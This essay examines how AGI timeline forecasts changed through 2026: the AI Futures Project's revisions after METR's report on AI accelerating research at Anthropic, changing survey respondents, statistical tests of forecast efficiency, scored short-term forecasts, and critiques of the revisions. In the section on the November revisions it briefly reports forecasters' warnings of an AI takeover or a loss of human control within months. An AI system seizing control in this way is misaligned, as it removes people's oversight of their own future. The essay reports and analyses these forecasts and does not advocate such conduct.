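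In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older rate, so he often put his forecasts about halfway between the two. By the end of 2025 he was convinced that the faster trend was continuing, and he revised his forecasts accordingly. He also says he had misread benchmark scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

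### August 2026

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described its forecasts as only slightly shorter than April's, but Kokotajlo's AC median moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030. The group had added coding uplift and revenue to its methods. Its forecasters also now assumed there would be no slowdowns, which by itself gave an earlier date for anyone who had previously allowed for them.

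Other changes had the opposite effect on later milestones. The model now included the time it takes to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast progress after the AC less likely. But a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise his estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave similar AC dates. But the group admits that its members might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs. The agreement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than if three people had worked separately.

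Events also seemed to have caught up with the scenario a little, with progress now at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier to account for this. AI was speeding up AI research by much less than in the scenario, partly because the group now thought the speed-up at the scenario's starting point had been smaller than they assumed when writing it. METR was about to report on this speed-up at Anthropic.

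### The update of 10 November 2026

METR's report implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. The AI Futures Project calculated that this put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the group's most aggressive model, run with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

Lifland and colleagues responded with several new estimates of when a SAR would arrive.

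| Method | What it does | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of improvement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends staff estimates of AI's help exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per capability point | Extends the growing benefit from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
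| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumes AI can keep accelerating its own software progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulations that match the estimate derived from METR's report | Median of February 2027 |

The research taste method gives July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. It includes no further speedup from automation. The recent pace is so far above the historical one that continuing it would probably produce a SAR by the end of 2027.

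The labour uplift method gives the latest date. This may be too late, because the method leaves out further automation and the group thinks an exponential may be too cautious. But Anthropic's staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the date too early.

Uplift per capability point has two dates because nobody knows how much AI was helping a year ago. If the staff's estimates are right, AI was already useful then, and extending the trend gives a SAR in December 2027. If AI made no meaningful difference a year ago, the whole speed-up happened in the past 12 months, and extending that steeper trend gives a SAR in July.

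Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence within about a year, and a SAR must come before that. This result depends on the assumption that better software alone, without more chips, can produce an explosion in capabilities. That assumption is one of the main points in dispute, so the model's date is not evidence that the explosion will happen.

### Filtering the simulations

The filtered method runs the existing AI Futures Model and keeps only the simulations with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. In those simulations, the median arrival date for a SAR is February 2027. This is earlier than the research taste method gives because the remaining simulations usually start with better research taste, typically that of a median human researcher in September 2026. They also allow automation to accelerate progress further.

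The date becomes later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the extra speed rises from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. That is very fast, but the simulations that reach 1.7 without this condition usually grow even faster.

This method calls for caution because fewer than 4% of simulations with Kokotajlo's inputs had reached 1.7 by November. When a model gives such a low probability to something that then happens, its equations may be wrong, and filtering can't correct them. It only finds the inputs that come closest to explaining the result. If progress at Anthropic jumped for a reason the model leaves out, the surviving simulations will match its speed for the wrong reason and may project later progress incorrectly. The group looked for explanations of the model's error but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

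Filtering also wrongly treats 1.7 as an exact measurement. Suppose a forecaster fully trusts a model that gives a 4% chance of a speed-up that large, or odds of 24 to 1 against. METR then publishes an estimate that is ten times as likely to appear if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. The odds fall to 2.4 to 1 against, and the probability rises to 29%. That is a large change, but the forecaster should still think the true figure is probably lower than 1.7. For the probability to pass 50%, the estimate would have to be more than 24 times as likely to appear if the speed-up is real, or the forecaster would need other reasons to doubt the model.

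METR's report was the largest single influence on Lifland and colleagues, but they had other evidence too. Zvi notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier. The report still surprised some well-informed forecasters. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

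Most of the group's methods depend on evidence from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or its recent models happen to do unusually well on benchmarks, several dates in the table are too early. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent. It warned of possible modelling errors, but thought them very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

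### The new medians

In August, Kokotajlo had given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his move to 2027 brought his median forward by roughly a year or more. Lifland moved much further, from a previous median of about 2030, according to a statement quoted by Zvi. He added that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

The group's probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so the median date falls before 2028 at the upper end and later at the lower end. Its members thus still disagree about how quickly AI that does all white-collar work will follow AI that does research, though they now largely agree on the date of the SAR.

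This is a real change of mind, because the same people made both forecasts, for the same milestone and under the same condition as in August. The group also used new methods in November 2026, but it looked for ways to revise its model because evidence about AI had contradicted it. In the second half of 2025, by contrast, a revised model had been one of the main reasons for Lifland's later dates. The December 2025 model had moved dates later largely because its estimate of AI's help before coding was fully automated was lower, but METR's report suggested that such help was already large.

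Other people also revised their forecasts after the report. Patel shortened his timelines, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicted very rapid progress with a potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. Christiano's prediction can't be compared directly with the others because it concerns a possible loss of human control, not a median date for AGI. Zvi agreed with the direction of these revisions, but not with a median as early as the group's.

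### Hassabis's changing ranges

In December 2025, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he said two to three. If his predicted dates had not changed, he would have said roughly four to nine years in October, so his remark about "updating nearer and nearer" does describe a change of mind.

The size of the shift depends on which of his earlier forecasts is used for comparison. Between the range of five to ten years and October's forecast, the midpoint moved earlier by more than four years. Measured from "2030 plus or minus a year", the other figure Marcus quoted, it moved by about one year.

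His ranges also narrowed from five years to one, but he hasn't given probabilities for them. The safest conclusion is that his central expectation moved at least a year earlier.

### When the respondents change

Another problem with comparing surveys is that different people may answer each time. The AI Impacts median for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey and another five years earlier in December 2024. Each survey asks a new set of recently published researchers, and many of those invited don't reply.

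A modest change in who replies can move the date without anybody changing their mind. Suppose every respondent thinks like either Anna or Ben from the earlier example, with a median of the end of 2030 for Anna and the end of 2050 for Ben. The average curve reaches 50% in mid-2041 if 30% of respondents think like Anna, and in mid-2038 if 40% do.

With well over a thousand respondents, chance alone is unlikely to change the proportions by ten percentage points. But people who are excited or worried about AI may have become more likely to reply or to enter the field. This could plausibly account for part of the five-year change in the latest survey. The effects would have to be very large to account for the 13-year change before it, which also took only about a year. Many researchers probably did change their minds then, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

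The latest survey median is also older than its publication in September 2026 suggests. The researchers answered before the slower progress that worried Kokotajlo in 2025 and the acceleration that followed. The survey's 2042 date and the AI Futures Project's November dates come from forecasts made almost two years apart, and they refer to different milestones.

On Metaculus, the median for weakly general AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, then moved earlier, reaching September 2027 by October. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already begun moving their forecasts earlier by April, but they were forecasting a different milestone. The Metaculus milestone has conditions that can delay it for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. New forecasters can also join the question, so the median doesn't track a fixed group of people.

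### People who have forecast more than once

One way to avoid this problem is to look only at people who have published at least two AGI forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty. An April 2026 comparison of such people showed the same three periods as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's histories. Most moved their forecasts earlier during 2023 and 2024, though some, such as the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, did not. During 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford joined Kokotajlo and Lifland in moving later, and only Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their forecast moved it earlier.

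The comparison required several rough judgements. It was meant to include only dates for AI that could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but it counted both a superhuman coder and the automation of 99% of remote work, which could be years apart. If someone switched from one to the other between forecasts, the comparison would show a revision that never happened. It also grouped the forecasts into four periods (2023 or before, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026), so it could miss someone who changed their mind twice within one period. Finally, it converted people's different ranges into 80% intervals, partly by guesswork.

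The guessed intervals affect the apparent width of each forecast more than the direction it moved, and grouping by date shouldn't often reverse that direction. Changes of definition are a more serious concern, but they are unlikely to explain why everybody brought their forecasts forward in 2026, because people would all have had to switch to easier milestones in the same few months. The bigger problem is that the group is small and selected. Forecasters who haven't changed their minds have less reason to publish a second date, so the comparison may leave them out.

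These forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo revised his forecast in February 2025 because of an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, and in August 2026 he chose a longer doubling time for coding uplift partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower. Lifland has named Cotra's revised date and the people he spent time with as possible reasons for his own changes. When several of them revise their forecasts in the same direction at once, they may be responding to a single argument or result, as many did in November 2026 after METR's report.

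## Whether the revisions show a systematic error

Two standard checks can detect predictable errors in a series of forecasts, even when we don't know what the right forecasts would have been. The first tests whether past revisions predict later ones. The second compares the size of the changes in probability with the forecaster's gain in certainty.

### Do past revisions predict later ones?

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it incorporates all the information available at the time. That information includes the forecaster's own past revisions, so successive revisions of an efficient forecast are uncorrelated. He ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50. Forecasters who had just revised upwards tended to revise upwards again.

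Forecasters who take in news too slowly produce this pattern. Suppose a new AI model justifies raising the chance of AGI by 2030 from 20% to 30%, but a forecaster closes half of the remaining gap each month. The forecast goes to 25%, then 27.5%, then 28.75%. After the first revision, anyone who knew the forecaster's habits could predict that the next ones would also be upward.

In Kokotajlo's and Lifland's histories, 13 of the 17 revisions that followed an earlier one went in the same direction as the one before. If each direction were a coin flip, 13 or more would match only 2.5% of the time. The evidence for a systematic error is weaker than that figure suggests, because the two men work together and changed direction at about the same times, which leaves far fewer than 17 independent observations. Their histories also switch between milestones, and the median of a forecast with a long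 late tail can move the same way many times in a row without any mistake by the forecaster.

### Movement and uncertainty

The second test uses probabilities for a fixed date. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a sound forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the probability goes from p to p′, the difference between the two is

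(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

A sound forecaster expects p′ to equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Forecasters show too much movement if they keep changing their minds without becoming more certain, and too little if they become certain after revising very little.

Suppose somebody's probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 10% to 15%, 25%, 20% and then 45%.

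| Forecast | Change | Squared change | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | | | 0.0900 |
| 15% | +5 points | 0.0025 | 0.1275 |
| 25% | +10 points | 0.0100 | 0.1875 |
| 20% | −5 points | 0.0025 | 0.1600 |
| 45% | +25 points | 0.0625 | 0.2475 |

The movement is 0.0775. Uncertainty should have fallen by that much on average, but it rose by 0.1575.

This doesn't show that the forecaster made a mistake, because the equality holds only on average. A sound forecaster who starts at 10% can have up to a 22% chance of reaching 45% at some point. Futures in which AI stalled and the forecast fell to zero would offset this rise in the average, but nobody can observe them.

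Waiting for the question to resolve wouldn't settle the matter either. The total movement would be 0.38 if AGI arrived by 2030 and 0.28 if it didn't, compared with an expected 0.09. But for a single sequence, Augenblick and Rabin's result only limits the chance of movement of at least 0.38 to at most 24%. Under their tighter bound, total movement would have to be more than 1.64 to reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that one forecaster who started at 10% made no systematic error.

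The test therefore needs many sequences. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when their total movement is at least 3, which would take 39 sequences like this one. They applied it to the forecasts of more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. Those forecasters changed their minds too much, whereas the ones Nordhaus studied seem to have reacted too slowly, so neither error is a safe default assumption about AGI forecasters.

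The sequences must also be independent. Suppose ten sound forecasters all give AGI by 2030 a 20% chance and are waiting for the same report. The report has a 10% chance of finding very fast progress, which would raise each forecast to 47%, and a 90% chance of not finding it, which would lower each to 17%. If it does find very fast progress, all ten forecasts rise by 27 points. An analyst who treated these as ten independent surprises would put their combined probability at one in ten billion, instead of the actual one in ten, and conclude that the forecasters had been badly wrong. METR's report on Anthropic led to much the same situation in November 2026.

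### Why AGI is hard to test

The movement test's result for AGI can also depend on which date the analyst picks. The formula gives a positive number whenever a forecast moves towards 50%. Someone who becomes convinced that AGI is near might go from 10% to 45% for 2030 and from 60% to 90% for 2050. The same change of mind then produces too much movement in the 2030 forecast, by 0.28, and too little in the 2050 forecast, by 0.06. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a steady drift towards one outcome, which is the error people suspect here.

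Most forecasters also publish dates, not probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values can be likely for a sound forecaster if we don't know how wide the forecaster's distribution was. If the distribution over dates has a standard deviation of 10 years, its variance is 100, so the squared revisions to the mean should add up to about 100 by the time AGI arrives. Eleven revisions of three years each would fit within that total. Medians, which people usually publish, don't follow this rule.

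Nobody seems to have published either test on AGI forecasts. The closest work is *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (April 2026), which plots the direction of revisions by people who have forecast more than once, but doesn't test them. Its author agrees that people shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise, but treats other people's past revisions as a reason to revise now. That makes sense only if the past revisions were too small, and a chart of directions can't show whether they were.

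### Forecasts that have resolved

Short-term forecasts of AI progress provide more direct evidence, because many have already turned out right or wrong. In October 2026, Todd scored about 18 months of these forecasts, including his own as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The table combines his results with those of Lifland and Kokotajlo, who graded *AI 2027*.

| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
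|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
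| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, by mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 74.5% |
| 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | Respondents to a forecasting survey | 81% |
| OpenAI is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | *AI 2027* | October 2025 |

Most of these forecasts underestimated the speed of progress. Todd often expected faster progress than other people did, including most of the panel on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. He finds that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. Experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

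Todd's forecast of a 6-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too optimistic. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. An OpenAI model appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take years to confirm the proof. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

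The errors are weaker evidence of a bias than their number suggests, because they are not all independent. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the open problems all depend on the kind of reasoning that AI companies began to train for in 2024, so someone who underestimated that development would underestimate progress on all three. The revenue errors are more independent, but not completely, because better models bring in more customers. Forecasters also overestimated SWE-bench results, even during a period of fast progress.

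### How *AI 2027* scored

*AI 2027* was one of the few prominent forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of actual progress from 65% of the scenario's pace to about 75%. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he scored.

The overall percentage combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Computing power mostly grew on schedule, though Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

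The score for time horizons depends on which of the group's curves counts as the prediction. Progress was 66% as fast as the group's published curve predicted, but that curve contained an error. It was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the model the group was using at the time.

Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted for slower growth in computing power and staff. This put the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030, about a year later than if they had only stretched the scenario to match its early pace. The adjustment was reasonable, but nine months later the group's forecasts were much earlier than those dates.

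### The 2022 tournament

An older set of forecasts shows how far off a careful process can be, in either direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months, paying them for accuracy and awarding prizes for good written explanations. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports their dates for an "advanced AI" that passes a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answers questions across many fields, solves interview-level programming problems and learns *Montezuma's Revenge*.

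The median superforecaster expected this in 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046. Metaculus forecasters now give November 2030 for a harder milestone that also includes the model car. If they are roughly right, the easier milestone will be reached before 2035, outside the superforecasters' 90% interval.

The tournament ended on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so some of that error could be bad luck. But the participants had already noticed the pattern that now looks like a bias. Some teams argued for earlier dates because recent progress had beaten predictions and other forecasts had been getting earlier. Others objected, reasonably, that this put too much weight on the recent past. Still, this debate is the best evidence in these records of an error that people could have corrected with what they knew.

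The institute and Hadshar cautioned that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such long periods, and that there was little evidence that their skill extended to technical subjects like AI.

Some of the participants' numbers were also inconsistent. In a survey soon after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years (by 2072). The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. When stated beliefs are this unstable, a later revision may only reflect a change in how the question was asked. Random errors in the reported probabilities also make forecasters appear to change their minds too much in the movement test.

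### What could explain the shortening

Several explanations are compatible with forecasts that keep moving earlier. They make different predictions about 2025, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and several others moved later.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Does it fit 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Underreaction to news | Runs of revisions in whichever direction the news points | Yes |
| Straight-line extrapolation of a curve | Dates that are too late while progress compounds | No |
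| Anchoring on respectable dates | Dates that follow opinion in the field | Possibly, since moving later was moving towards the mainstream |
| Copying other people | Many people moving together, in either direction | Yes |
| Incentives | A steady lean towards early or late dates | Poorly |
| Selection of who forecasts | Changes in group medians but not in individuals | No |
| Plain surprise | Revisions in both directions after unexpected evidence | Mostly |

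**Underreaction** explains why revisions come in runs, but not their overall direction. That depends on most of the news since 2020 having favoured earlier dates, and the benchmark results suggest that it did. Slow learning is hard to tell from sensible caution. Todd's forecasts in early 2025, halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one, were good if both trends were equally likely to continue. But suppose each new model that kept up with the fast trend was twice as likely to appear if that trend was going to last than if it wasn't. After four such models, even odds would become 16 to 1 in favour of the fast trend, and anyone still forecasting halfway would be updating too slowly.

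Zvi thinks many people made this mistake in 2026. He says a lot of the November revisions look like corrections of earlier failures to update, and he asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. He has a point, since Anthropic's public statements had already described a large speed-up. People had good reason to discount claims from a company with an interest in them, but if its leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, many people discounted those claims too much.

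According to *Belief updating*, a set of teaching materials from the University of Bonn, the same person can overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. A forecaster might therefore revise their AGI timeline too much after a single impressive demonstration, which is a weak signal, and still adjust too slowly to two years of steady growth, which is a strong one.

Extrapolating exponential growth in a straight line soon produces large errors. Suppose an AI's time horizon rises from half an hour to one hour in four months. Someone who expects another half hour every four months will forecast 2.5 hours after a year and 4 hours after two. If the horizon keeps doubling instead, it will be 8 hours after one year and 64 hours after two. Todd admits to a similar mistake in reading benchmark scores, and this kind of mistake may explain much of the error among people who don't follow AI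 closely.

This explanation can't account for the AI Futures Project's revisions, because the group extrapolates exponential or steeper curves, and its early models, if anything, curved too sharply. METR's estimate still surprised the group.

**Anchoring** is harder to test. Many people in 2020 would have found a date in the 2030s absurd, and some readers of Cotra's biological anchors report suspect that she would have adjusted other inputs if her model had produced such a date. She said her 2022 revision came mostly from more thought and discussion, not from events, which suggests she could have made it earlier. But she had only one study of algorithmic progress to work from, which could explain the model's most important error without any social pressure.

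**Copying** can make any of these errors bigger. During the 2022 tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% as they discussed the question, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters' dates now appear to have been much too late. Agreement within a group is therefore poor evidence that the group is right, and this includes the forecasters who agreed in November on 2027.

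Incentives give people a reason to name early or late dates, but not to keep changing them. Heads of AI companies benefit when investors expect a breakthrough soon, yet Anthropic's Amodei was among those who moved their dates later in 2025. Selection may explain part of the movement in surveys, but it can't explain an individual's revisions.

Under **plain surprise**, people are wrong about as often as they expect to be. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell inside his intervals and two were much too slow. If these were 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five 26% of the time. His record is therefore quite compatible with bad luck, especially since both misses concerned benchmarks that reasoning models were good at and so were not independent. It's harder to attribute the 2022 superforecasters' miss to bad luck, because their interval was already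 very wide.

Kokotajlo moved his dates in both directions as news came in, which also fits surprise better than a constant bias. In 2025, Lifland moved his dates later because of model corrections. These could be a sign of avoidable mistakes, but the mistakes had made his dates too early.

### The case that the latest revisions go too far

Even if forecasters have mostly been too slow, they may not be now. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. After an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, it is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives roughly six and nine hours, which is 41 and 33 times longer. The original *AI 2027* curve was too high by a factor of more than 100.

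Some of this gap was already known. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the code may need only a tenth of the time. Naam acknowledges both this and the AI Futures Project's earlier warning of a large gap. A forecaster who requires a time horizon of a year before calling something an Automated Coder has already allowed for much of the gap, so subtracting the gap again would count that part twice.

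A constant gap would also add only a fixed delay. If the doubling time is four months, a 33-fold gap adds about 20 months, or about seven if the forecast already allows for the tenfold difference between experts and other programmers. A growing gap, which Naam also reports, would matter more.

The same company's data also provide the best evidence against his view. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were therefore more successful on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

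A rough calculation suggests how both sides could be right. Put the two groups of tasks at three and six hours, and assume that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the length doubles. These are the implied time horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

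The 80% figures are extrapolations, because success rates were well below 80% in both groups of tasks. Still, the October figure is close to Naam's. By this calculation, AI is quickly getting better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but its reliability on short tasks is improving only slowly.

Naam says that each doubling of METR's 80% time horizon has come with a gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which would mean a doubling every 3.7 months. The time horizon on real tasks at OpenAI has grown almost that fast at 50% success but not at 80%.

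Agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. The success rate an agent needs depends on how easily its failures can be caught and corrected. If a person can quickly spot a failed attempt and start again, 50% may be enough to speed up research a lot. It isn't enough for an Automated Coder unless AI can also catch the failures reliably, because a company that dismissed its engineers would have nobody to do so.

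Researchers also value AI more than a 16-minute horizon would suggest. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports another internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These answers are opinions, and people have overestimated AI's help before.

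OpenAI warns that some of the rise in success rates may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Researchers may have learned to choose tasks that agents do well, which would make progress look faster than it is, but they may also have begun handing over harder work, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

Naam has another reason to doubt the recent revisions. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If Imas and Garicano are closer to right, there is less reason to expect further acceleration, because spending can't keep growing at that rate.

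### Dates that didn't hold

Critics of early timelines also point to the record of technology executives. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that from 2015 to 2025 Elon Musk said almost every year that fully autonomous driving would arrive within about a year. The commenter suspects that other executives also keep predicting a breakthrough that stays the same number of years away.

That pattern is a systematic error, because anyone could have predicted each revision from the previous ones. But in that pattern the predicted date moves later by a year every year, while forecast dates for AGI have mostly moved earlier. Musk's record is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of short timelines from people who are selling the product, but it doesn't explain why AGI forecasts have shortened.

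Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is more useful because it comes from forecasts about AI. Under this rule, something forecast to take six months takes six to 18, or one to three times as long. Applying those multiples to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035. But the rule may not apply here, because nobody has checked it on forecasts of several years, and AGI may be held up by problems that don't arise for a product due in six months.

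In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to extending any early growth rate for long. A baby may double its weight in four months, but it won't keep doing so until college. He applies this to METR's chart and to a projection that Anthropic will have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030. He is right that fast growth has to end eventually, but forecasters who expected AI to return to its slower pre-2024 rate have done badly so far. So the objection is much stronger against dates that need several more years of fast growth than against dates that need one.

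### Do benchmark errors carry over to AGI?

Someone whose forecast for FrontierMath was three years too late isn't necessarily three years too late on AGI. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 expected AI to master difficult benchmarks in 2030 and then to need six more years to fill the gaps between benchmarks and real work, which puts AGI in 2036. Suppose AI instead masters the benchmarks in 2026.

If the remaining gaps are as hard as the forecaster thought, and work on them starts only now, the date becomes 2032. If work on them was under way all along and has gone no faster than expected, the date stays at 2036. A forecaster who considers these two cases equally likely will have a mean date of 2034, so the date moves earlier by only half of the four-year benchmark error. The date could even move later if AI mastered the benchmarks because they required less general ability than people thought.

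Mathematics is one area where the error did carry over. Todd had expected a big gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those on FrontierMath, and having new insights. AI then solved many open problems soon after it mastered the benchmark. But a computer can often check a proof, and Marcus argues that current techniques probably work best in areas like mathematics and coding for that reason. Mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to work that is harder to check.

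80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure it are still rather odd: simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop with AI managers that deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These experiments are too few and too new to show a long trend, so forecasters can't yet check whether they have been underestimating progress on messy work as they did on benchmarks.
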